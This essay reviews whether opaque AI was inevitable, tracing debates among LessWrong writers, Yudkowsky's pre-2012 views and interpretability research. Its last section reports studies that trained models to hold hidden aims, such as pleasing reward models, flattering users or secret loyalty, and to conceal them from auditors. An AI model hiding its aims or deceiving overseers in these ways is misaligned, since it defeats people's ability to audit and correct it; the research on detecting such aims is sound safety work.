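Deep learning made catastrophe more likely only if people would otherwise have built something safer. If they could have built an AI whose designers understood its reasoning, they lost something valuable by using deep learning instead. But perhaps every design that works would have been about as hard to read. In that case, pessimists may still be right to worry about opaque AI, but researchers had no better technology to choose.

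In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked LessWrong's readers what more readable kind of AI Yudkowsky could have had in mind. He asked whether programmers would write into the AI's source code, for example, that tires are usually black. If so, they would also have to write that some tires aren't black, that muddy tires don't look black, and so on for everything else in the world, until the code was too long for anyone to follow. If not, they must have written a learning algorithm that let the AI find out about tires for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and Yudkowsky has always counted GPT-3 as inscrutable.

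In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a machine knowledge by writing in facts by hand. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), people entered about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start learning by reading and doing its own experiments, but it never did. Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years, so he must have wanted some kind of machine that learns instead, and it isn't obvious that its knowledge would have been any easier to read than a neural network's.

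### Rain, sprinklers and random strings

Models based on logic or probability look like good candidates. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a well-known kind of causal diagram to argue that they aren't. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Written as probabilities, the whole diagram is

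$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1)\,P(x_4\mid x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5\mid x_4),$$

where $x_1$ is the season, $x_2$ rain, $x_3$ the sprinkler, $x_4$ wetness and $x_5$ slipperiness. If each of these can take two values, eleven numbers are enough to fill in the equation.

A computer can use this model without the words "rain" and "sprinkler." Wentworth points out that the same equation could describe his sleep, with the season affecting his exercise and the temperature of his room, both affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting how much he gets done the next day. If somebody replaced all the names with random strings, the program would give the same answers, but a reader couldn't tell what it was about.

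To find out, she would have to work out what each node corresponds to in the world, perhaps by turning on a sprinkler and watching which node changed. Researchers who suspect that a neuron detects trees have much the same job. A node that a programmer has named "tree" may not reliably track trees, and the name is no evidence that it does. Wentworth adds that people may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they already understand an unlabeled neuron.

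Some readers objected that the names in a hand-built model can refer to real things, since the programmer can take the season from a calendar and connect the sprinkler node to a sensor on the valve. Wentworth answered that this works only if a person builds the entire model, and that no such model could do what neural networks do. To compete, the system would have to invent most of its own nodes, and nobody would name them. He conceded that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates them than when people write them.

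Another reader thought the structure was valuable even without the names. Someone looking at the equation can see, for instance, that $x_5$ depends on everything else only through $x_4$. If researchers discovered that a neural network was using a known method of inference on an enormous diagram like this one, they would be delighted, even if they couldn't tell what the nodes meant. They would already know this about a system built that way. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

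### When size stops mattering

In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic model can solve a problem with 5 unlabeled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to read. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in any useful sense, even though the ratio is still 1,000. Someone who looked at one parameter every second would need five seconds for the smallest model and about 83 minutes for the next, but about 32,000 years and 32 million years for the two large ones.

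Byrnes expects any model good enough for AGI to be very large. A researcher who works on probabilistic programs disagreed, citing large models that people can read, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of worldwide epidemics. No single person understands the whole of any of these, but teams wrote them and can improve them. Byrnes replied that he was worried about a model perhaps a billion times more complicated, which would have to include knowledge about tires, not wearing white after Labor Day, and which trick to try on a math problem. He thought such a model would be somewhat easier to read than a neural network but still a disaster.

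This seems right to me as far as knowledge of the world goes.

Programmers can read the game engine because they decided in advance what would go into it, and nobody can do that for everything an AGI would have to know.

### Blaming the world instead of the matrices

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, replies to Yudkowsky's frequent description of neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices." 1a3orn thinks there is probably no alternative that is much easier to understand, and argues that a universe in which intelligence requires an enormous number of simple, connected units would look exactly like ours. Evolution there would make animals smarter by giving them bigger brains, even if this made childbirth dangerous. Birds, which need light heads, would pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers would spend decades writing clever special-purpose programs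 for vision and translation, then watch large networks overtake them within a few years.

1a3orn doesn't claim that this is proof, and the evidence from evolution is fairly weak. Evolution had to build minds out of living cells, and it also never produced a radio, which people were able to build. The engineers' failures are better evidence because they could try anything, though they had only decades.

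1a3orn argues that if intelligence does need a vast network, digital neural networks are the most readable kind. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, which makes their interactions much harder to follow than a series of matrix multiplications. Measuring the strength of even one connection in an analog device or living tissue could be a major undertaking. Anyone with a copy of a digital network can read every weight exactly and rerun any calculation.

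1a3orn's other argument is that networks are hard to read because of what they learn. Image networks detect lines and curves, then combine them to detect eyes and faces. A language model has to deal with anything people write about, including things that don't exist, so any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand at first, whatever its design. But 1a3orn doesn't think networks will stay unreadable, and compares them to Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations, which an astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of understanding but which Kepler used to discover his laws.

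Another LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about ordinary software. The computer scientist Alan Kay thinks it's absurd that Windows and Microsoft Office contain about 400 million lines of code. The commenter used to agree, but now thinks the code is long because Word lets people do almost anything to a document, whereas the much shorter typesetting program TeX makes them learn strict rules. An AI can't make the world follow rules the way TeX does with its users. Someone replied that Word's programmers can still change one part without knowing the rest, because they understand the simple ideas reused throughout the code. People can't yet do that with an arbitrary part of a large language model.

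Experiments suggest that the world's complexity is not the only reason AI models are hard to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code about equally well, cutting away everything each model didn't need for 20 simple tasks. What remained was about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. One sparse model closes a string with the correct quotation mark by using one unit to detect quotation marks and another to tell single from double, then copying the answer to the end.

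Both models had learned from Python code and predicted it about equally well, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. Some of the confusion evidently comes from ordinary training. But by Byrnes's standard, a 16-fold improvement wouldn't help much with a trillion connections, and the sparse models are so inefficient that Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the best AI.

### A theorem about simple predictors

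In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result that some people cite as showing that opacity was inevitable. He considered programs, called predictors, that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each digit before seeing it. A predictor $p$ learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length $K$ of the shortest program for it.

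Now take any predictor and write a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit of this new sequence wrong, yet the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. It follows that a predictor able to learn *all* sequences of complexity up to $n$ must satisfy

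$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. To learn every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits, a predictor must be about a billion bits long.

The theorem covers predictors that can handle every sequence, including ones designed to defeat them, and an AI may not need to be that versatile. A long program can also be readable. Legg describes a predictor that comes close to the limit. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and copies one that has matched the data so far. To determine which programs to wait for, it needs the number of them that produce digits forever, and that number makes up nearly all of its length. The procedure would be uselessly slow, but it is easy to follow. So the theorem implies that a powerful predictor must contain a lot of information, but leaves open whether people could understand how the predictor uses it.

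### The case for a slower, designed route

Several people who answered Byrnes thought Yudkowsky had wanted something of this kind. The designers would know how the AI stored and revised its beliefs, how it chose actions, and where its goal was stored, although nobody would write in or read a billion facts about tires. One commenter suggested that an unreadable model of the world would be acceptable as long as people could read the values, which might be far simpler. This is a good answer to Byrnes's dilemma, and close to the original plan for Friendly AI.

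Another argument comes from computer security. Engineers who need a secure program restrict how they write it so that they can prove things about it afterward. Someone who downloads an arbitrary program and then tries to prove it safe may fail, even if the program is tiny. The Collatz rule, for example, halves a number if it's even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Mathematicians failed for decades to prove that repeating this always leads to 1. A careful designer would avoid making an AI's safety depend on questions like that, but nothing in gradient descent rules them out.

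In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose letting a powerful AI find the proofs. People would have to understand only the specification, which lists what the system must and mustn't do, and a proof checker that might be a few hundred lines long. They wouldn't have to read the AI's reasoning. But somebody would still have to write the specification, and MIRI's researchers couldn't write a satisfactory one for an off switch.

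Cole Wyeth, another LessWrong writer, thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to look like noise once it has learned a great deal and modified itself (*Glass box learners want to be black box*, 2025). Compressing a file removes its patterns until what's left looks random, and compressing knowledge may have the same effect. Even the simplest algorithms might develop aims of their own as they learned. Wyeth still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could make AI much safer, because people could choose more wisely what it optimizes.

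None of the people defending a designed route could point to one that worked. MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent, which Soares announced in 2018, had largely failed. This is weak evidence that there was nothing to find, because MIRI was small and the rest of the field was working on something else.

One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that intelligence comes down to linear algebra and not logic, because linear algebra works so much better. Another reader replied that if linear algebra will probably kill everyone and logic probably won't, people should agree to use logic even though it works worse. The commenter answered that rule-based systems had fallen behind in the 1990s and wouldn't work even with decades more effort, so the only options left were a permanent worldwide halt or hoping that a superintelligence would like keeping humans as pets. The reader's proposal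 makes sense if logic would eventually have worked. But it also requires every company and government to give up a faster method, and an agreement strong enough to achieve that could probably slow down deep learning too.

### Readable networks

The best evidence that people had the option of building readable AI now comes from deep learning itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes analyzing a finished network from building one to be readable. In a network built to be readable, the readable parts must contribute to the computation, so that changing them changes the output. This partly answers Wentworth's complaint that the labels on a diagram do nothing, though a part that affects the output can still have the wrong label.

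Researchers disagree about how serious the drawbacks of making models readable are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that forcing weights to zero still makes models less capable and takes much more computing power, and that the models become hard to read beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that when the method works, people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary networks.

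*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes language models that researchers trained to use concepts people can understand, with the largest using about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. The penalty for readability was small and didn't grow with scale, and the larger models used the concepts in ways closer to their human meanings. The researchers conclude that opacity is "not a law of nature" and that a readable model as good as the best ones is feasible.

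That conclusion extrapolates beyond the models they trained, and a model that uses familiar concepts could still have aims that nobody notices. But if they're right, 1a3orn and Byrnes were too pessimistic, and so were the people who blamed deep learning, because these readable models are neural networks too. The danger from opacity would then come largely from companies' decision to train for performance alone, and companies could have chosen differently without abandoning neural networks.

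### What a lost hope is worth

Suppose, though, that opacity really was inevitable. Someone who used to hope otherwise should still become more worried when she finds out. Let $q$ be the chance she once gave to readable AI being possible, $r_R$ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and $r_O$ the risk if it isn't. Her original estimate was

$$q\,r_R + (1-q)\,r_O.$$

If $q$ is 40%, $r_R$ is 50% and $r_O$ is 90%, this comes to 74%. When she learns that every workable route is opaque, her estimate rises to 90%. The risk was 90% all along, so deep learning didn't add those 16 points to the danger.

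Now suppose a readable route did exist, but companies ignored it and will never go back. Her estimate again ends up at 90%, but this time the companies' choice raised the risk from 50%. In both cases she could say that deep learning made her more pessimistic, but only in the second did anyone make the world more dangerous by choosing it. Someone who had always thought opacity was inevitable would have started with $q$ at zero, so she would have no reason to change her estimate in the first case.

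1a3orn admits that having no easier alternative "could be very bad news," particularly for people who expect AI soon and doubt that anyone will learn to read networks in time. It also changes what those people should ask governments to do, which could be to fund or require a readable design if one is possible. Otherwise, governments can pay for better ways of reading networks or stop companies from building the most powerful ones.

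The comparison can also favor deep learning. Someone who thought the most likely alternative was a copy of a human brain, or a tangled network of artificial neurons firing at different times, should be relieved that researchers ended up with matrices they can at least copy, pause and inspect.

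## What pessimists wrote about neural networks before they succeeded

People who say that opaque AI dashed their hopes may be remembering those hopes in a way that suits their current views. What they wrote before 2012, when deep networks began to succeed, is better evidence because they didn't yet know the outcome.

In his early writing on neural networks, Yudkowsky warned that they would be a dangerous way to build powerful AI, and he didn't expect anybody to succeed with them. Their later success contradicts his forecast, but it doesn't show that his warning was wrong.

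### Programming thought by hand

In September 1998, a member of a mailing list suggested imitating the brain with artificial neural networks and predicted that memory, analogy and intuition would emerge from them. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) called both this approach and the older one, in which programs reason by manipulating symbols, "flat wrong". He wrote that programmers would have to create thought by hand, with a lot of hard work. In the AI he was planning, a high level resembling conscious thought would direct fast, stupid algorithms, much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

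That message doesn't mention safety. He objected to neural networks because he thought intelligence wouldn't simply appear inside them, so his earliest statement on the subject was a mistaken forecast.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described what he expected instead. He divided intelligence into many specialized, interdependent processes arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. This partly answers Byrnes's 2025 question about what more readable kind of AI Yudkowsky could have had in mind. He seems to have wanted a machine whose designers would know what each level was for, even if it learned most of its facts by itself.

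### The nightmare scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) described neural networks as a safety problem in his chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft of the chapter is dated 31 August 2006. He argued that nobody could invent Friendly AI at the last moment and add it to a finished design. Neural networks had improved through decades of tinkering, he wrote, but their users had no idea how they made decisions, and the people improving them hadn't been thinking about long-term safety.

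He had a different complaint about evolutionary programming, in which engineers vary programs at random and keep the ones that do best. He wrote that it usually produces code that does what the engineers asked in the situations they tested, but that the code "may also do something else on the side." He thought that a Friendly AI would have to keep exactly the same goal through many rounds of rewriting itself, and that evolutionary programming was unsuited to this.

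Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers hadn't foreseen what later ones would need. In his "nightmare scenario", mature, powerful and publicly available techniques could produce unfriendly AI, but building friendly AI would mean redoing three decades of research from scratch.

Years before neural networks succeeded, Yudkowsky identified a defect in them and said that their success would be bad news. This is the best evidence that pessimists didn't invent their complaint about deep learning after the fact. In 2018 MIRI tried to find a replacement for gradient descent, something Yudkowsky had feared would be necessary.

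However, he gave no probability for the nightmare, and he was warning about any technique developed without safety in mind, not only neural networks. He also warned about other technologies, and someone who describes enough dangers will probably describe one that comes true.

### What he wrote in 2008

Yudkowsky didn't think neural networks were mysterious by nature. In a 2008 essay he pointed out that a simple one can be exactly the same thing as a standard probability calculation. Suppose a program has to decide whether a message is spam ($C$) from clues $x_1,\dots,x_n$, such as words it contains, and that within spam, and within ordinary mail, the clues are independent of one another. Then

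$$P(C \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid C)}{P(x_i \mid \neg C)}.$$

A unit in a neural network can do this by adding up its weighted inputs and passing the total through an S-shaped curve, as long as the weights equal the logarithms in the sum. If spam and ordinary mail are equally common, and the message contains two words that are 4 and 3 times as common in spam, the odds are 12 to 1 and the unit's output is about 92%. Yudkowsky guessed that this was one reason neural networks often worked so well. He expected any success to have an explanation, even if a network's designers said they had no idea how it worked.

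He went further in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (17 November 2008), calling a neural network "more analyzable" than a traditional symbolic program. The network does its work on a chip, where people can look at it. A symbolic program may contain a statement like "Human(Socrates)" that gets all its meaning from the person who typed it. Wentworth made much the same point about labels in 2022.

This counts against the view that Yudkowsky always considered neural networks the more opaque option. He was comparing them with symbolic programs, which he also thought were hopeless, not with the AI he wanted to design, and the networks he was writing about usually had only three layers. Still, someone who had read only this essay wouldn't have guessed that he considered opacity their main defect.

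The essay mainly criticized the argument that people should switch to neural networks because logic had failed to produce real AI for decades. Yudkowsky replied that one method's failure doesn't show which other method will work. He added that neural networks had also been failing for 30 years, though he didn't think this alone justified any conclusion. In a comment under the essay, he described himself as "no fan of neurons."

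LessWrong readers disagree about how to judge this. Some say he was only making fun of people who expected neural networks to work because brains have neurons. One suggested that he might have kept quiet about a promising method if he thought it was dangerous, in which case his silence isn't much evidence of what he expected. That's possible, but he can't get credit for a prediction he never recorded. A critic who collected his remarks from these years concluded that someone who expected neural networks to work wouldn't have written them. That seems right, because he repeated the mockery in several essays without ever saying that the networks might soon improve.

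In "Magical Categories," from the same year, Yudkowsky made a clearer mistake by underestimating what a neural network could learn from examples. He asked why nobody could make a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, and answered that people in the 1950s had hoped AI would be that simple but were wrong. AlphaZero later learned chess by training a network on games against itself. A defender pointed out that DeepMind's programs also searched through possible moves. But DeepMind had reported that one of AlphaGo's networks, without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that does search.

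Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories" was mainly about goals. Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching an AI to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then having it pursue what it had learned to recognize. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill the world with molecular smiley faces, because the examples would have taught it a category that matched happiness only in the situations they covered.

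Yudkowsky and Shane Legg both took part in the 2008 discussion under the essay. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI would certainly learn to recognize what wins people's approval, since it would need to predict them, but that this would include bribes and deception. Developers face the same problem when they train a language model on human ratings and it learns to please the raters.

### A supercomputer and enough venture capital

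That December Yudkowsky was debating Hanson about how AI would arrive. Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, called it "pure fantasy" to think anyone could get human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He thought a mind also needed an enormous amount of content, and told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to find a way to inherit big chunks of what humans already knew. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture depended on deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind could start out with a small group of programmers as its teachers.

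Neither of them described a language model, though Hanson came closer. Companies gave their networks the human inheritance he wanted, but they did it by training a general-purpose architecture on huge quantities of fairly raw text.

Yudkowsky published *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* the next day. In it, he recalled a man who asked whether he used neural networks. Yudkowsky told him "emphatically not," and the man said that neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how your AI works is bad. He argued that even if someone could build an AI that way, they would have no reason to expect a good result, and for all they knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans."

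He then listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- Raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain, and run the best neural networks on it.
- Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
- Type in a vast number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and copy it.
- Evolve an AI with a really huge amount of computing power.

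He wrote that the last two would eventually work, but he didn't include the first, which fairly describes what OpenAI and its competitors later did. So although he correctly predicted in the same essay that people would end up unable to say why their AI should be safe, he was wrong about how that would happen.

When LessWrong later reposted Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform the alternatives even though people don't understand them. The reader was right about what people can build, and Yudkowsky had been too dismissive. But the reply doesn't answer his question about how people would know that the result was safe.

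### Methods that pessimists would have preferred

Before anyone knew which technology would succeed, pessimists had said that some would be better than others, and had given fairly specific reasons. This counts against the criticism that they find bad news in any technology.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that MIRI was citing by 2013, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to approve mortgages. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When given ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. Decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests, and Bayesian networks, which are probability diagrams like Wentworth's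 model of the wet sidewalk, are easier to inspect. With one of those, an auditor may discover that the algorithm uses applicants' old addresses to identify people from poor areas.

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, testing a bank's algorithm on ten applicants shows that something is wrong, but an auditor needs to see inside the algorithm to learn what it is. They thought seeing inside would matter more for an AI with general intelligence, since nobody can test it in every situation it will face, so people would have to verify what it was *trying* to do.

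MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) turned this preference into a rough ranking. Logic-based programs were usually the easiest to inspect, because each statement has a precise meaning. Neural networks, explicitly including deep learning, were among the hardest. MIRI suggested extra funding for the more transparent methods and for making the others more transparent. After taking this position, MIRI would have had trouble presenting the success of logic-based AI as the worst possible news.

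Pessimists were neither the first nor the only people to hold this view. MIRI quoted Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI "are as nothing compared to" those of neural networks and evolved programs. Margaret Boden had asked for programs to be intelligible as early as 1977. Engineers who worked on safety-critical systems already distrusted neural networks, since nobody could show that a network would behave well on every possible input. MIRI therefore deserves credit for agreeing with them before neural networks succeeded, but not for discovering the problem. The agreement also helps MIRI's case, because engineers who weren't predicting catastrophe had the same complaint.

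MIRI then questioned its own ranking. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to read than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but MIRI asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something. And a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't match any human concept isn't necessarily easier to read than a large neural network. MIRI also noted that a computer copy of a human brain would be mostly a black box if anyone could make one today.

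Byrnes and Wentworth raised the same doubt years later. It makes the size of the update uncertain but doesn't reverse its direction, since MIRI never suggested that neural networks would be *more* readable than the alternatives.

### How good a forecaster was he?

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reviews Yudkowsky's forecasts about technology. Garfinkel called the record "at best fairly mixed" and thought Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views with too much confidence. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky was far too sure in the 2000s that AI would advance in a sudden leap, when the arguments for this still had large gaps.

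Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples. After a long discussion, he conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and said he might drop one example. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky was overconfident. An alignment researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people without a mixed record have mostly avoided big claims. Another reader thought nobody had been more worth listening to on AI risk than Yudkowsky between about 2004 and 2014, but agreed that he was often overconfident.

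These replies give better reasons to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously than to trust his probabilities. Someone who reads that he is 95% or 99% sure of catastrophe has good reason to discount the number. But he could be badly overconfident and still be right that an unreadable AI is more dangerous than a readable one. His record is little help in judging that claim, so readers have to assess the argument itself.

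Critics have sometimes made the record look worse than it is. In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, claimed that Yudkowsky was still saying around 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another user quoted his 2008 statement that traditional symbolic systems wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon." The writer said the 2015 or 2016 remark had been in a Facebook group. In January 2026, after finding the old comments, the writer added a note admitting they had misremembered important details and telling readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

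Yudkowsky had rejected both symbolic AI and neural networks since 1998, so he did not back symbolic AI and later change his mind. His forecast about neural networks was still wrong, whichever alternative he preferred.

It's harder to say when Yudkowsky changed his mind. Bouchard (2023) asked LessWrong this in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, starting from Yudkowsky's 2008 criticisms. In his 2016 essay on AlphaGo, Yudkowsky was already impressed by what existing methods could do, but he didn't yet say that deep learning would lead to AGI.

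Few people made much better predictions at the time. One LessWrong commenter, who had followed neural networks in 2008, recalled that they were unimpressive and that even an enthusiastic laboratory had achieved little beyond winning a contest to recognize handwritten digits. As the commenter remembers it, everyone except Legg expected success to take far longer than it did, and Legg was partly right for the wrong reasons, because he relied heavily on neuroscience discoveries that later proved unimportant. Yudkowsky's mistake was therefore common, and it counts against him mainly because he was so scornful of people who turned out to be right.

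### Which reasons for alarm came first?

The pessimists' best-documented complaint was that neural networks are opaque. Pessimists had made this complaint by 2008, and in 2013 MIRI explicitly applied it to deep learning.

The pessimists covered the lack of a written goal less fully. Yudkowsky had warned that evolved programs might do something besides their intended task, and that an AI could learn the wrong goal from good examples. In December 2008 he added, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that testing can't guarantee that people have given an AI their values. Someone could assemble most of the modern argument from these remarks, but he was criticizing proposals to let an AI learn its goal from examples. He hadn't yet described a network that does well in training while acquiring a different aim. Hubinger and his colleagues described that problem in 2019.

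Yudkowsky had already made half of the argument about speed, that safety research would need a long time. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he noted that researchers took seventeen years to get from the perceptron, a simple network of 1957, to a workable way of training networks with more layers. If he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed a few hours, or three days at most. He concluded that people who thought AI was 30 years away, and therefore saw no need to work on Friendly AI yet, had "moldy jello in their skulls." If theory is that slow, losing time is bad, but none of these early writings predicted that neural networks would be the reason people lost it.

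His bad forecast makes it more believable that he became more worried. If he had confidently expected opaque networks to succeed, he would already have accounted for the danger, and their success would have given him little reason to worry more.

How much deep learning's success should have alarmed Yudkowsky depends on what he expected instead. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that the default outcome was an unfriendly AI, built by researchers "with shallow insights," that would improve itself haphazardly, and that a friendly one would require deep insight. Deep learning was a surprise, but it fits that default quite well. If he already thought in 2008 that people who didn't understand their AI would probably get there first, learning that they were using neural networks should have alarmed him only a little more. But he didn't say how probable he thought the default was.

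## What can now be learned about a trained model's aims

Opacity and the lack of a written goal would matter less if people could find out what a trained network is aiming at. Researchers have tried to do this by examining a network's internal calculations, reading the reasoning it writes down, and inferring its aims from its choices.

### Features and circuits

A language model represents the information it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every word the model reads. Researchers can record every activation, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept across many of them.

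To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate parts of the first one using pieces that are easier to name. In simplified form, if $x$ is the list of activations going into a layer and $y$ is what the layer produces, the imitation calculates

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

The researchers call each entry of $a$ a feature. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the two tables of weights to bring $\hat{y}$ close to $y$ with as few active features as possible, which leaves roughly a hundred active at each word.

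To name a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it. If the passages all concern Texas, they call it a Texas feature. They then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activation of later ones, and discard the weak connections. The remaining connections form a circuit, a chain of features leading from the question to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method, with 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the circuit went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found that before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet,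 it had often already activated features for its last word, such as "rabbit," and this affected how it wrote the line.

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that researchers couldn't tell whether a model was planning to kill anyone. Researchers can now sometimes detect that a model is planning a rhyme, which is real progress on the same kind of question. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained a small part of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half of the poems. Their method studies an imitation of the model, and it takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another, without explaining why. In a smaller test model, the imitation's top choice for the next word matched the original's only 50% of the time, on prompts that left out the easiest cases. Researchers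 could easily miss a plan to deceive someone in the parts that the imitation gets wrong.

### Searching for a planted aim

Knowing how a model found the capital of Texas is different from knowing its aims. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a model's aim. They gave the model an aim themselves because the test required one they already knew.

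During training, companies often use a program called a reward model to score an AI's answers. Marks and colleagues invented a research paper listing 52 strange preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about it. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why it did so. Its hidden aim was to please reward models, even when they were wrong.

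Four teams who didn't know any of this tried to find the aim. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Later work suggests that the training data mattered more than access to the model's insides. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI auditors could find the same aim using features extracted from the model's own training documents, but failed when the features came from a collection that left those documents out. The features may therefore have worked mostly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the aim. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, there might be no such document to find.

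Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to read the aim more directly. They trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations $h$ in ordinary English, and another copy to reconstruct $h$ from the description $z$ alone. Training reduces

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that captures more of what is in the activations should allow a better reconstruction. The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text. The finished system's reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

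Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI auditor investigated a model with a hidden aim. When given natural-language descriptions of the model's internals, the auditor identified the aim 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals.

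This is probably the best evidence so far that people can read an aim out of a network. It is also a low success rate, for an aim that somebody had put there. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and that her method would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 46\%.$$

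If a model had the aim, ten independent audits would find it about 80% of the time, so ten clean results would lower the chance that the model has it to about 16%. But repeated audits aren't independent if they all miss the aim for the same reason. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to a later layer of the network, the descriptions never mentioned reward models.

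The descriptions can also raise false alarms, because they sometimes include things that aren't there. One described a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers can catch this kind of mistake by checking the original text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them in other ways.

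*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing more broadly, on 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Using ordinary conversation alone, it made at least one correct guess 35.5% of the time.

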